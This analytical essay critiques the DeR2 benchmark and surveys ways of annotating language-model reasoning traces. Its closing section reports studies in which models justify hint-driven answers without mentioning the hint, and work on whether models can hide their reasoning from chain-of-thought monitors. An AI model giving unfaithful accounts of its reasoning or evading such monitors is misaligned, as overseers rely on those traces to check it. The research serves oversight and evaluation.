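For u, the method requires a certain vector at position i to lie in a subspace where uᵢ − 1 coordinates are zero, which gives uᵢ − 1 equations. The same holds for v. The solver stops at the last position where any of the permutations has a descent, which is a position where the next number is smaller. Since u = 2143 has a descent at position 3, the solver counts three positions.

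| | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equations from u = 2143 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 4 |
| Equations from v = 3124 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 3 |

The answer is 7, which agrees with the system that Pak and Robichaux write out.

DeepSeek-V3.1, a 2025 model, received the question with a list of six concepts and a theorem. The list included a description of the lifted formulation, the fact that the last descent sets the range of positions, and the theorem that turns each condition into equations. The model first wrote that the lifted formulation creates a system of bilinear equations. It then asserted that the number of equations is the total number of descents in u, v and w₀w, and answered 2 + 1 + 1 = 4.

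The model computed w₀w and counted every descent correctly, but it followed a rule that isn't on the list, so this isn't an execution slip. It looks like heuristic substitution, although it is unclear whether adding up descents is a familiar shortcut or something the model invented. Pak and Robichaux do mention a quick test that adds descents, in which a coefficient must be zero if w has more descents than u and v together. The model may have borrowed from that test, but there is no sign of it in the written reasoning.

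Ying and colleagues attribute the model's failure to a lack of core concepts. The concepts they say it "severely omitted" include the coordinates, the last descent and the theorem, all of which were in its prompt.

The list also assumes some background knowledge. It names the subspaces in the theorem but omits how many coordinates are zero in each and the fact that the coordinates already account for w₀w. A solver who wrote equations for all three permutations would add 0 + 3 + 1 and reach a final answer of 11. A wrong answer to this item could therefore come from a gap in knowledge even when the concepts are supplied.

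### Scores under the four conditions

Ying and colleagues tested 14 models, mostly from 2025, and ran each one twice under each condition.

| Condition | What the model receives | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Question only | The question | 55.9 |
| All documents | The question, the relevant documents and the distractors | 51.2 |
| Relevant documents | The question and the relevant documents | 62.9 |
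| Concepts supplied | The question and the list of concepts, without documents | 75.4 |

The drop in a model's score from supplied concepts to relevant documents is meant to measure how many points it loses by having to find the concepts in the text. The further drop to all documents is meant to measure how many more it loses because of distractors.

| | Claude Opus 4.1 | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Lost between supplied concepts and relevant documents | 72.4 − 52.0 = 20.4 | 83.8 − 71.4 = 12.4 |
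| Lost to distractors | 52.0 − 40.0 = 12.0 | 71.4 − 71.1 = 0.3 |
| Lost even with the concepts supplied | 100 − 72.4 = 27.6 | 100 − 83.8 = 16.2 |

GPT-5.2 was the best of the 14 models in every condition, but it lost about as much as the average model (12.5 points) when it had to find the concepts in the documents. Distractors barely affected it (a 0.3-point difference), whereas they lowered the average model's score by 11.7 points. Resistance to distractors doesn't simply follow general ability, since Gemini 3 Pro lost 14.6 points while the smaller Gemini 3 Flash scored 1.2 points higher with distractors than without. With only two runs per score and no published confidence intervals, differences as small as 0.3 or 1.2 points are best treated as zero.

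*DeR² Sandbox*, the benchmark's project page, uses "retrieval loss" for two different drops in score, so a quoted figure could refer to either. One is the drop from supplied concepts to relevant documents. The other, used in the leaderboard's retrieval loss column, is the drop from supplied concepts to all documents, which includes the effect of distractors. By the leaderboard's definition, the loss is 32.4 for Claude Opus 4.1 and 12.7 for GPT-5.2.

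### What else differs between the conditions

The subtraction doesn't isolate the effect of having to find the concepts, because several other things also change between conditions. Supplied concepts are in the prompt, whereas the model has to use a tool to list supplied documents, open them one at a time, and decide when it has read enough. Any text longer than 30,000 characters is cut to its first and last 15,000. Many theoretical papers are longer than that, so a theorem from the middle of one may never reach the model.

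The concept lists can also contain part of the problem, so a model that receives one may learn which problem to solve as well as how to solve it. Another published item asks for a black hole solution in bumblebee gravity, a modified theory of gravity, with an "external coupled matter field". Gemini 3 Pro, given all the documents, noted that the derivation had been cut from the paper it was reading. It worked backwards from a later section and gave the solution for a black hole without charge. The reference answer has an extra term for electric charge because the matter field is electromagnetic, which the concept list specifies but the question does not.

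A third item requires the running time of "the proposed algorithm" for learning an attention layer, a component of language models, but does not specify the algorithm. Claude Opus 4.1, given only the question, assumed a standard method and multiplied the number of training samples by the time needed to process each one. The concept list describes the actual algorithm, which ends in a brute-force search that dominates the running time and that Claude could hardly have inferred from the question.

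Ying and colleagues chose these three cases to illustrate failures, so the cases can't show how common such questions are. In two of them, though, the list supplies information that a solver needs just to understand the question. Such underspecification may explain some of the 12.5-point drop from supplied concepts to relevant documents.

Surprisingly, 12 of the 14 models scored lower with all the documents than with none. Gemini 3 Pro fell from 64.2 to 53.7, and Claude Opus 4.1 from 49.3 to 40.0. Only GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash improved. Ying and colleagues call this a failure of mode switching, in which a model abandons a workable line of reasoning based on its own knowledge and fails to build another from the documents.

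That may be right, but the instructions could produce the same pattern. In the document conditions, they tell the model not to guess and to answer only once it can justify the result from what it has read. The question-only instructions have no such rule, so they leave the model freer to use any partial knowledge it already has of the answer. Rerunning the document conditions with permission to use outside knowledge would help separate the two explanations.

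### High scores without any help

Models averaged 55.9 when given only the question, which is oddly high for a benchmark where each item was one that a calibration model had failed three times in a row. Newer models may have more knowledge, and some source papers may have been in their training data. But DeepSeek-V3.1, a close successor of one calibration model, still scored 52.2, and Doubao-1.6 scored 50.6.

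Luck accounts for some of this, because a model that solves an item 30% of the time still has a 34% chance of failing it three times in a row. Partial credit probably accounts for more. The published table labels the scores as accuracy, but the model judge, ByteDance's Doubao-Seed-1.6, is instructed to give a mark between 0 and 1. An answer that captures the core idea but contains noticeable errors gets 0.5, so it could have counted as a failure during calibration and still raised the reported score.

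The benchmark's questions are no longer guaranteed to require knowledge that a model lacks. GPT-5.2 scored 65.8 unaided and 18 points higher when given the concepts. It could probably have answered many of the questions it got right with the concepts supplied without them, so those correct answers provide little evidence of whether it can apply an unfamiliar concept from a description.

### The points lost with the concepts in hand

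With the concepts supplied, Claude Opus 4.1 still lost 27.6 points and GPT-5.2 lost 16.2. These figures only loosely measure the share of problems on which a model had the right concepts but failed to execute them.

Because answers can earn partial credit, these figures measure the percentage of marks lost, not the percentage of answers that were wrong. Claude's 27.6 could mean that 27.6% of its answers earned no marks, or that 55.2% earned half marks. The judge also assesses completeness and reasoning quality, so a model can lose marks on a correct answer by skipping steps.

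The models may have lost marks through misfitted rules, execution slips or heuristic substitution, or because they lacked background knowledge that the annotator took for granted, as in the permutation problem. The judge might also have marked some answers wrongly, and Ying and colleagues report no comparison between its marks and those of human experts. The judge is one of the 14 models tested, but its score of 70.8 with the concepts supplied is below average, so there is no obvious sign that it favours its own answers.

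The size of the remaining loss depends on how the annotators selected the items. They excluded items that the calibration model always solved with the concepts, which would have raised scores in this condition, and items that it never solved, which would have lowered them. The average model's 24.6-point loss is therefore not an estimate of how often models fail to execute concepts in theoretical science generally.

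Comparisons between models are safer because all the models face the same items, but selection may distort these comparisons too. DeepSeek-V3.1 had the lowest score with the concepts supplied (69.8), and Doubao-1.6 tied for third lowest. The annotators used models from both families for calibration, so the benchmark may contain an unusual number of problems that are especially hard for those families.

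Ying and colleagues offer better evidence of trouble with execution, reporting that accuracy falls as problems require more concepts, even when the prompt supplies them all. The model no longer has to find the concepts, so the extra difficulty presumably lies in using them together. Ying and colleagues also describe models that apply only some of the constraints, apply concepts in the wrong order, or lose track of intermediate results. However, their published plot covers only the condition with all the documents. Problems with more concepts may also be harder in other ways, and nobody tested whether the models could apply each concept alone, which would be necessary to establish a composition failure.

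They also report that supplied concepts help most on problems whose answer is a derived formula. They suggest that on these problems a model working from documents often recognises the definitions but fails to carry out the construction the documents describe. The gain could equally come from the concept list stating the needed formulas outright.

### What the written reasoning shows

To look beyond the scores, Ying and colleagues analysed the chains of thought of five models: Claude Opus 4.1, DeepSeek-V3.1, Doubao-1.6, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1. The same Doubao model that graded the answers extracted every concept that a model used in its reasoning and compared the result with the annotator's list. A concept on both lists is a true positive (TP). One that the model used but the annotator did not list is a false positive (FP), and one that the annotator listed but the model did not use is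 a false negative (FN). Two standard measures follow:

precision = TP / (TP + FP)

recall = TP / (TP + FN)

In the permutation problem, the annotator listed seven items. Suppose the judge credits the model with two of them, the lifted formulation and Schubert varieties, and counts the invented rule about descents as an extra. Precision would be 2/3 and recall 2/7.

The judge also labeled the errors in a sample of up to 50 wrong answers for each model in each condition. It could give each answer one or two of four labels: a missing core concept, a misunderstood or misused core concept, a reasoning error, or a numerical or formal error. The averages below come from the five models' rows.

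| Condition | Precision | Recall | Missing concept | Misused concept | Reasoning error | Numerical or formal error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 0.30 | 0.28 | 39.4 | 2.6 | 38.8 | 3.2 |
| All documents | 0.30 | 0.28 | 40.2 | 7.0 | 40.2 | 4.0 |
| Relevant documents | 0.30 | 0.28 | 34.0 | 4.0 | 37.0 | 2.8 |
| Concepts supplied | 0.73 | 0.69 | 9.2 | 3.6 | 8.4 | 0.4 |

Two of the published averages for supplied concepts don't match the figures for the individual models. The paper gives an average precision of 0.766, which is higher than the precision of any of the five models. The correct figure is 0.726. The paper also gives an average of 3.8 misused concepts per model, but the five counts are 5, 6, 5, 2 and 0, which average 3.6. The average scores for the 14 models match the individual figures.

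The precision and recall figures are hard to trust. With only the question, these five models used 28% of the concepts the annotators considered necessary, yet earned 55.2% of the marks. The relevant documents raised their average score to 61.7 without raising recall. Either many problems can be solved without the listed concepts, or the judge often fails to recognise a concept expressed in different words. Both would make recall rise sharply when the list is in the prompt, since the model can then follow the annotator's approach and repeat their wording.

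Because recall stays below 1 even with the concepts supplied, Ying and colleagues draw the stronger conclusion that models cannot comprehend unfamiliar concepts. But a model that leaves out a listed concept may have understood it and not needed it, or may have applied it without saying so. In the second case, its written reasoning is not fully faithful.

### Testing the headline claim against the labels

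If models name concepts correctly but fail to execute them, most failures with the concepts supplied should involve misused concepts or faulty reasoning. Across the five models, the judge assigned 46 labels for missing concepts, 18 for misused concepts, 42 for reasoning errors and 2 for numerical or formal errors. Conceptual labels therefore outnumber procedural ones by 64 to 44, although Ying and colleagues write that the remaining failures in this condition are mostly procedural. GPT-5.1 is the only model with more procedural labels than conceptual ones, by 7 to 6, and it had no misused concepts.

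"Missing concept" is the most common label even when the prompt supplies every concept. The judge receives the annotator's concepts and rationale and the model's concepts and reasoning, but no information about what the prompt contained. It therefore gives the same label whether the model lacked a theorem or was given the theorem and did not use it. Missing concepts make up 43% of the labels with the concepts supplied and 47% with only the question, so this label hardly separates a lack of knowledge from a failure to use it.

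Some of the 46 missing concepts may therefore be examples of what the headline describes. The permutation problem is probably one, because the model named the lifted formulation but then ignored the theorem needed to apply it. In other cases, the model may never have mentioned the concept, which would be a failure to select the right rule from a list. The "reasoning error" label is ambiguous in the opposite way, because a model can reason badly without having named the relevant concept.

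Misused concepts account for 17% of labels when the model has the list, up from 3% when it has only the question. This fits the view that supplying concepts shifts some failures from identification to execution. However, the numbers are small, and the count of misused concepts per model barely changes. Their share rises mainly because the other labels become much rarer.

It is also unclear which answers received labels. In the other three conditions, each model has between 71 and 96 labels, consistent with around 50 wrong answers with up to two labels each. With the concepts supplied, each model has only 13 to 28, too few for 50 answers with at least one label each. There may have been fewer than 50 wrong answers to sample. But the judge was instructed to give a label "when the matching quality is insufficient", and it may have skipped wrong answers whose concepts matched the reference well.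 Those would be the clearest cases of naming the right concepts and failing to execute them, so the table could undercount the failure described in the headline.

The main claim thus rests mainly on Ying and colleagues' reading of individual cases. The published table counts labels but doesn't link them to what the model had stated. A direct test would check whether, in each wrong answer given with the concepts supplied, the model had correctly stated the concept that its next steps violated.

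### Other designs and later scores

*Demystifying Scientific Problem-Solving in LLMs by Probing Knowledge and Reasoning* (2025) had already tested models on science questions with the needed knowledge added, to separate knowledge from reasoning. *IsoSci* (2026) supplies no knowledge. It uses 144 pairs of problems from physics, chemistry, biology and earth science. The problems in each pair share the same reasoning structure but need knowledge from different fields. If a model solves one and fails the other, the benchmark attributes the difference to knowledge. This avoids concept lists that give away part of the problem, but it relies on the two problems being equally hard apart from the knowledge they need.

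The newest published DeR2 scores appear in ByteDance Seed's *Seed2.0 Model Card* (2026). Seed2.0 Pro, the largest of the company's own models described there, scored 58.2, behind Claude Opus 4.5 at 60.4 and GPT-5.2 at 69.0. There seem to be no published scores for the models that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google released later in 2026.

The model card doesn't specify which of the four conditions its DeR2 scores come from. Its description of DeR2 as a test with noisy documents suggests that the distractors were present, but for the four models that appear in both sources, the card's scores are closer to the original results without distractors.

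| Model | Original score, all documents | Original score, relevant documents | Score in the model card |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 71.1 | 71.4 | 69.0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 53.7 | 68.3 | 66.1 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 66.0 | 64.8 | 66.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 45.2 | 59.1 | 58.9 |

If ByteDance Seed left the distractors out, its scores agree with the original results to within 2.4 points. If it included them, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 12.4 and 13.7 points higher than models of the same names did originally. Much of their original loss to distractors would then have come from the test set-up, such as the reading tool, the cuts to long documents or the models' reasoning settings. Either way, the models had to find the concepts themselves, so the scores don't measure how well Seed2.0 or Claude Opus 4.5 executes concepts it has been given.

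## Finding the failing step from written reasoning

The label counts for DeR2 cannot show whether a model had stated the concept that its next step violated. Finding that out requires process-level annotation, in which someone reads the solution and labels its steps or concepts as well as its final answer. Readers mark different things under each annotation scheme, so the schemes can reveal different failures.

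### Marking the first wrong step

The simplest scheme is to find where a solution first goes wrong. Mao, Kim and Zhou (2024), in *CHAMP*, used 270 high-school competition problems and marked the first wrong step in 540 solutions by four models. They counted only objective mistakes, such as a miscalculation or a misread question, not strategies that merely looked unpromising.

GPT-4 Turbo, the strongest of the four, reached the right answer to 56.7% of its problems but wrote a fully correct solution to only 22.4%. With oracle help, in the form of the relevant concepts and hints, GPT-4's share of solutions labeled fully correct rose from 17.6% to 33.8%. This improvement did not show in its final-answer accuracy, which barely changed, from 54.4% to 52.9%. Each of these figures is based on about 68 problems.

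Those models are long out of date, but the scheme is still in use. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) introduced PRM800K, a dataset of labels for 800,000 steps from 75,000 model-written solutions. Crowdworkers marked steps as correct, incorrect or neutral, and stopped at the first incorrect one. *ProcessBench* (2025), from Alibaba's Qwen team, tests whether models can find the earliest error in a solution or report that there is none.

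Stopping at the first error is sensible, because it is hard to judge whether a step that builds on a mistake is correct. But the label records only where the error occurs, so it doesn't distinguish choosing the wrong rule from fitting a rule to the problem incorrectly or making a slip in execution. The scheme also depends on some step being wrong in itself, and a solver can drop a rule without writing anything false until the answer.

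### Comparing a solution with an expert's

An annotator with a reference rationale can check a solution for missing steps as well as errors. In *Unmasking Reasoning Processes*, Zheng, Zhai and colleagues (2026) reduced the rationale to a skeleton, a list of the intermediate assertions that a correct solution needs. Their 150 mathematics problems have skeletons of 2 to 10 steps. A model judge, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, compares each step of a solution with the skeleton and labels it valid or invalid. The judge accepts paraphrases, but the step has to commit to the assertion.

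A formula called HCRS (Hazard-aware Chain-based Rule Score) turns the labels into a score out of 10. If a solution has N steps and the skeleton has L, then

base score = 10 × (number of valid steps) / N

length penalty = 4 × r × eʳ, where r = |N − L| / L

first-error penalty = 5 × (1 − H(t − 1) / H_max)

Here t is the position of the first invalid step, and H is the cumulative risk of a first error up to a given step, estimated from the solutions of 14 models. An error at the first step loses the full 5 points, and later errors lose less. The length penalty is multiplied by 1.5 for solutions shorter than the skeleton and capped at 3 points. The score is the base minus both penalties, or zero if that is negative.

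This score doesn't depend on the final answer, so a solution with a correct answer can score low. Of 996 solutions with correct answers, 66 (6.6%) scored 3 or less, and Zheng and colleagues call these lucky guesses. The formula makes that interpretation doubtful for some of them. A five-step solution whose only invalid step is the first gets 8 − 5 = 3, even if the judge rejected that step because the solver took an unusual route. A flawless six-step solution to a problem with a four-step skeleton loses 3 points for its length alone.

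Experts can also write down what is wrong. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat et al., 2025) contains five datasets of correct and flawed solutions. In one, experts edited deceptive solutions to 191 graduate-level science questions so that the first error would be subtle but unambiguous, and recorded its location. In another, at least two experts reviewed every sentence of 452 model-written arguments about law, surgery and the constructed language Lojban, and explained whatever they found illogical, untrue or misleading. Unlike a mark alone, an explanation can record that a solver stated one rule and used another. Planted errors have known locations, but they may not resemble the errors that models make unprompted.

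Episode labels describe what a step is for, regardless of whether it is correct. *Understanding the Thinking Process of Reasoning Models* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) borrowed them from Alan Schoenfeld, who had recorded students thinking aloud as they worked on unfamiliar mathematics problems. Schoenfeld wanted to separate what a solver knows from how the solver uses it. The paper sorted 3,087 sentences written by the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 into seven categories: read, analyse, plan, implement, explore, verify and monitor. The monitor category covers remarks such as "But wait, hold on."

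### One solution under three schemes

Suppose a problem asks for the average speed of a cyclist who rides 30 km to a town at 15 km/h and returns by the same road at 30 km/h. The ride takes 2 hours out and 1 hour back, so the answer is 60 / 3 = 20 km/h. The skeleton has four assertions: the rule that average speed is total distance divided by total time, the distance of 60 km, the time of 3 hours, and the quotient of 20. The table shows the results of applying three schemes by hand to an invented solution that states this rule but then does not follow it.

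| Step of the solution | First wrong step | Skeleton | Episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Average speed is total distance divided by total time. | | valid | analyse |
| 2. The round trip is 60 km. | | valid | implement |
| 3. The mean of 15 and 30 is 22.5. | | invalid | implement |
| 4. So the average speed is 22.5 km/h. | marked | invalid | implement |

The solver switches rules at step 3, but the statement in step 3 is true. An annotator who marks only objective mistakes would therefore mark step 4, the answer, as the first wrong step, and that label shows only that the answer is wrong. PRM800K's neutral label would help because annotators could use it for a step that is technically valid but misleading.

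The skeleton shows the switch, because step 3 appears where the total time should be. The HCRS base score is 5, and the early error would probably bring the final score close to zero. However, a solver who wrote that 2 + 1 = 4 hours and answered 15 km/h would get the same labels in the same places. Heuristic substitution differs from an execution slip in whether the solver attempted the required assertion, and a valid-or-invalid label doesn't record this. A third label for assertions the solver never attempted would distinguish the two errors.

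The episode labels don't reveal the failure, because a correct solution could have the same sequence of labels. They are better suited to showing how a model divides its effort, for example whether it ever checks an answer against the rule it stated.

### Scoring understanding from the trace alone

*Right Answers, Wrong Reasons* tried to measure understanding and correctness separately. It used ConceptARC, which has ten puzzles for each of 16 concepts, such as "inside and outside". In each puzzle, a solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, infers the rule that turns one grid into the other, and applies it to a new grid. One model attempted every puzzle three times. A separate judge model read only the written reasoning trace and scored how well the trace captured the concept, regardless of whether the output was correct.

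In 38% of the 480 evaluations, or about 182, understanding and correctness did not match. These include both right answers from flawed reasoning and wrong answers despite sound understanding. Only the second kind fits the pattern of identifying a concept but failing to execute it, so if the judge was right, that happened in at most 38% of the evaluations.

That assumption needs support. *Brittlebench* (2026) asked a judge to rate reasoning traces on several separate qualities and found that all the ratings correlated at 0.9 or more. If a judge bases all its ratings on one general impression of a trace, it can't assess the choice of rule separately from its execution, even if its instructions tell it to.

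Earlier work on the same puzzles points to a different source of error. In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, people graded the rules that o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 stated in their answers. The stated rule almost always fitted the model's grid, even when the grid was wrong, so the wrong answers came mostly from wrong rules. Rules in a finished answer may be tidier than rules in a reasoning trace, which could explain some of the difference between the findings.

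The weak spots also vary between studies. *Right Answers, Wrong Reasons* found a large weakness in spatial reasoning (a standardised difference of 1.53). Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) found almost the reverse in *ConceptARC at Scale*, using a program they wrote to generate 1,600 new puzzles on the 16 concepts. Their best model, Qwen3.5-27B, solved 83% of test grids for the spatial concept "center" but only 33% for "count".

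Mondorf and colleagues also checked whether models had a stable rule without reading any traces, by having them solve ten grids for each puzzle. Qwen3.5-27B got 63% of individual grids right, but every model solved all ten grids for fewer than 24% of the puzzles. If errors fell at random, a solver with 63% accuracy would complete about 1% of the puzzles. The models therefore seem to have had a dependable rule for some puzzles and a less dependable one, or none, for many others.

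### Lucky guesses and reasoning after the fact

Nyandwi, Mathur and colleagues (2026), in *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive*, labelled such failures on a much larger scale. They collected 15,282 traces from 15 open models, mostly with 3 to 9 billion parameters, and had GPT-4o check each trace for a list of behaviours and failures. The table gives the results for the three text benchmarks, as percentages of all responses except where noted. A lucky guess is a correct answer with wrong reasoning, and post-hoc rationalisation is reasoning that works backwards from an answer.

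| Benchmark | Models | Right answers | Lucky guesses | Lucky guesses, % of right answers | Post-hoc rationalisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LogiQA2 (logic) | reasoning | 54.1 | 4.4 | 8.1 | 33.1 |
| | other | 58.4 | 11.8 | 20.2 | 34.8 |
| MATH-500 | reasoning | 81.4 | 7.9 | 9.7 | 22.9 |
| | other | 74.3 | 3.6 | 4.8 | 14.2 |
| MMLU-Pro (mixed subjects) | reasoning | 51.4 | 6.6 | 12.8 | 40.0 |
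| | other | 51.5 | 2.7 | 5.2 | 23.2 |

Models trained to reason at length still made lucky guesses, fewer than other models in logic but more in mathematics and on MMLU-Pro. On LogiQA2, models without this training took more shortcuts (34.2% against 20.3%) but still scored higher, which suggests that a quick impression of an argument's form is often enough to answer its questions.

The rates for post-hoc rationalisation are less trustworthy. GPT-4o was given the correct answer when it labelled the traces, and those it marked as post-hoc were right only 24.8% of the time, compared with 76.3% for the rest. A model can rationalise a right answer as easily as a wrong one, so the label may partly reflect whether the answer was wrong. The text of a trace also cannot show whether the model settled on its answer before making the argument.

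Larger models also take shortcuts to right answers. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (Ren, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) examined solutions to olympiad and research-level problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry. It counted a solution as a shortcut if the model replaced the step that the problem was meant to test, for instance by searching numerically for a value it should have derived. Testing candidates is legitimate if the problem calls for it and the solver covers them all. A panel of judge models flagged shortcuts in 8.2% of the correct answers by Gemini 3.1 Pro, 21.0% of those by GPT-5.5, 23.7% of those by Claude Opus 4.8, and 44.1% of those by GPT-4.1, a much weaker model from 2025.

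### How far annotators and judges agree

Each of these rates depends on who assigned the labels. Raw agreement overstates how consistent annotators are, because two people who label at random will sometimes agree. Cohen's kappa corrects for this with the same formula that Mancoridis and Hitzig used to adjust their self-consistency scores, so 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect agreement.

| Comparison | What they labelled | Agreement | Kappa |
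|---|---|---|---|
| Two clinicians (Recchia and colleagues) | Whether a sentence about surgery is flawed | 79.9% | at least 0.56 |
| Two Lojban experts (Recchia and colleagues) | Whether a sentence about Lojban is flawed | 84.1% | at least 0.65 |
| GPT-4.1 and human annotators (Li and colleagues) | Episode of a sentence | 80.5% | 0.76 |
| GPT-4o and three other judges (Nyandwi and colleagues) | Behaviours in a trace | 83.7–88.8% | 0.46–0.56 |
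| Three-model panel and PhD experts (Ren and colleagues) | Whether a solution relies on a shortcut | 75.4% | 0.45 |

The kappas for the clinicians, the Lojban experts and the three-model panel can be calculated from published counts. Li and colleagues' 80.5% comes from a test subset, but the same model with the same instructions reached 68.1% on all their annotated sentences.

Judges do best when the question is narrow. *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (2026) gave OpenAI's small open model GPT-OSS-20B a list of specific criteria for each problem. The model's judgments agreed with those of two human annotators on whether a solution met a criterion in 89.3% of 664 cases (kappa 0.76), and on which step the criterion concerned in 80.7%. Whether a solution used the required reasoning is a broader question, and much closer to the question of whether a model followed its stated rule.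 On that broader question, Ren and colleagues' panel caught only 61% of the shortcuts that experts had identified. Only one expert labelled each solution, so it is unclear how often two experts would have agreed.

Ren and colleagues treat their rates as lower bounds because the panel missed more shortcuts than it falsely flagged. But the rates are lower bounds only where shortcuts are common. The panel also flagged 17% of the solutions that experts had passed. With these error rates, it would overstate the share of solutions with shortcuts whenever the true share was below about 30%. The false-alarm rate must vary with the material, since the panel flagged only 2.2% of solutions to textbook problems. Even so, Gemini's 8.2% could well be too high.

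Locating an error is harder than noticing one. Recchia and colleagues asked programmers to assess arguments about whether a piece of code worked. Individual programmers judged 92.2% of the arguments correctly, but their explanation of the error matched the reference annotator's in only 59.6% of the flawed ones. For arguments that reached the right verdict for a wrong reason, the match rate fell to 26.4%. Some of this disagreement reflects real ambiguity about which error is the main one, and a Claude model decided whether two descriptions matched. Even so, when flawed reasoning leads to a right conclusion, one expert's explanation of the flaw is not reliable enough to treat as fact.

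A skeleton does not always help a judge either. In Zheng and colleagues' tests, scores from Gemini 3 Pro correlated with human scores at 0.64. The judge's agreement with people, measured by weighted kappa, was 0.61 when it had the correct answer but no skeleton, and 0.44 when it had the skeleton. Zheng and colleagues suggest a judge without a skeleton more readily accepts valid alternative routes. The human rubric also gave three of its ten points for a correct final answer, which may have favoured the judge that focused on the answer.

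The most consequential bias is crediting work the solver never did. In *An Enigma of Artificial Reason*, Sun, Yeo and colleagues (2026) took mathematics solutions with correct answers and spoiled the reasoning by removing an essential step, shuffling the steps, replacing the argument with a circular one, or deleting a premise from the problem. Nine reasoning models then graded the solutions, with instructions and examples that told them to penalise such flaws.

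All nine models solved at least 94.7% of the original problems. When grading, OpenAI's o1 caught 25.2% of the spoiled solutions, GPT-5 caught 51.6%, and Claude Fable 5, the best, caught 83.4%. When the answer was also wrong, every model caught at least 97.4% of them. All the models did poorly on solutions with a missing step.

In one problem, a group of 60 vehicles had twice as many cars as trucks, and the task was to find the number of trucks. The spoiled solution based its answer of 20 on an invented "Principle of Quantifiable Equilibrium". GPT-6 Astra gave it full marks and credited the student with a sum over the two groups that the student never wrote. The grader could solve the problem itself and apparently read its own working into the solution.

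People in the same study caught 74.5% of the spoiled solutions, slightly below the 80.8% of problems they solved. They too were close to chance when a step was missing. They saw only problems from an easier, grade-school set, so the comparison with the models is not quite fair.

This bias matters most when a solver names the right rule and then gives the right answer without showing the steps in between. The judge is likely to fill in the missing execution steps and credit them to the solver. When the answer is wrong, the judge has a reason to look for the error. Showing the judge the trace without the answer removes part of the bias, but a capable judge can still work out the answer.

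### Whether the trace shows what produced the answer

Even a perfect annotator only describes the text of a trace. Treating the trace as a record of how the model reached its answer assumes that the trace is faithful, which it may not be. A model can restate a rule that plays no part in its answer, as the cyclist's solver did, or use a rule or cue that it never mentions.

Researchers can test whether a model's written reasoning leaves out an influence on its answer by adding a known influence to the prompt and checking whether the reasoning mentions it. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023) gave models example questions whose correct option was always "(A)". The models then chose "(A)" more often on new questions, and accuracy fell by as much as 36% on some biased prompts. In their written explanations, the models justified the biased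 answers without mentioning the pattern.

Reasoning models do the same less often, but still frequently. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues added hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured a certain option. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in 25% of cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. In the rest, an annotator would find an argument from the subject matter and no mention of the hint that changed the answer.

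Other experiments test whether the written steps affect the answer. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) describes a 2025 study by researchers at Northeastern University and Berkeley, in which 30% to 60% of the thinking steps of open reasoning models had little causal effect on their answers to mathematics questions. Removing half the steps barely hurt performance. This is weaker evidence of unfaithfulness than it sounds, because a solver who checks a result twice could lose either check without changing the answer, even if both checks accurately record what the solver did.

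A model can also reason correctly in its trace and then give the wrong answer. Rao, Rachuri and Vemuri (2026), in *Correct Chains, Wrong Answers*, gave models chains of logical operators, such as AND and OR, under unfamiliar names. On chains seven operators deep, Claude Sonnet 4 made 31 errors, and in all 31 the written reasoning was correct but the declared answer was not. An annotator reading only the steps would find no failing step, because the failure occurs between the last step and the answer.

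A model under pressure can also reason its way to the correct answer and then give a different one. *The Chain Holds, the Answer Folds* (2026) studied cases where adversarial prompts made Qwen3-32B, a 2025 model, give up a correct answer. On three sets of questions, 50% to 55% of the traces in these cases still reached the correct answer. With thinking switched off, the share was 13% to 15% on the two sets compared. The samples were small, and the 95% interval for one of the three sets runs from 39% to 62%. The judge had to extract each trace's conclusion without seeing the question or the correct answer, which avoids one bias described above. The ConceptARC study would count cases like these as sound understanding with a wrong answer, even though the trace contains no failure of execution.

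Training may not do much to close the gap. Pavel Izmailov of New York University, who also works with Anthropic's reasoning model team, told Quanta Magazine that he thinks the chances are "not very high" that current methods reward faithful chains of thought.

The main reply is that faithfulness depends on the task. Emmons, Jenner and colleagues (2025), in *When Chain of Thought Is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors*, distinguish a chain of thought that rationalises an answer from one that computes it. If a model can't solve a task without writing, it has to write out the intermediate results. When they repeated earlier unfaithfulness experiments with harder versions of the hidden behaviour, the models' reasoning appeared in the text. Models could learn to conceal it, but only with substantial help, such as detailed strategies written by people or repeated optimisation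 against the monitor.

Chen and colleagues' finding that their models were less faithful on harder questions is compatible with this, because what matters is how difficult the process someone wants to detect is, not how difficult the question is. A hint that gives away the answer is easy to use however hard the question is, so the models didn't need to write out how they used it.

For concept execution, the reply supports relying on some parts of a trace more than others. In a long calculation, the model probably needs the intermediate values it writes down, so a wrong value is good evidence of where the work failed. It may not need the sentence that names the rule. A solver could follow the rule for average speed without stating it, by writing "2 hours, then 1 hour, so 60 / 3 = 20", while the solver who stated it then ignored it. An experimenter can test whether the model uses the stated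 rule by replacing it with a different one and letting the model continue. If neither the later steps nor the answer changes, the stated rule was probably not guiding them.

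## Long procedures and the failure to combine correct steps

A model can follow the right rule throughout and still reach a wrong answer. It may make an execution slip in a long procedure, or it may have a composition failure. In the cyclist problem above, a model with a composition failure would find the 60 km and the 3 hours when asked for each separately, but would fail to find the average speed even when given both.

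Errors in individual steps and failures to combine correct steps are easy to confuse, because a longer problem has more steps to get wrong and more results to combine. DeR2 accuracy fell as problems required more concepts, and either kind of failure could be the cause.

### How slips accumulate

Suppose a model gets each step right with probability p, its errors are independent, and it never corrects one. Its chance of completing n steps without an error is

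P(all n steps correct) = pⁿ

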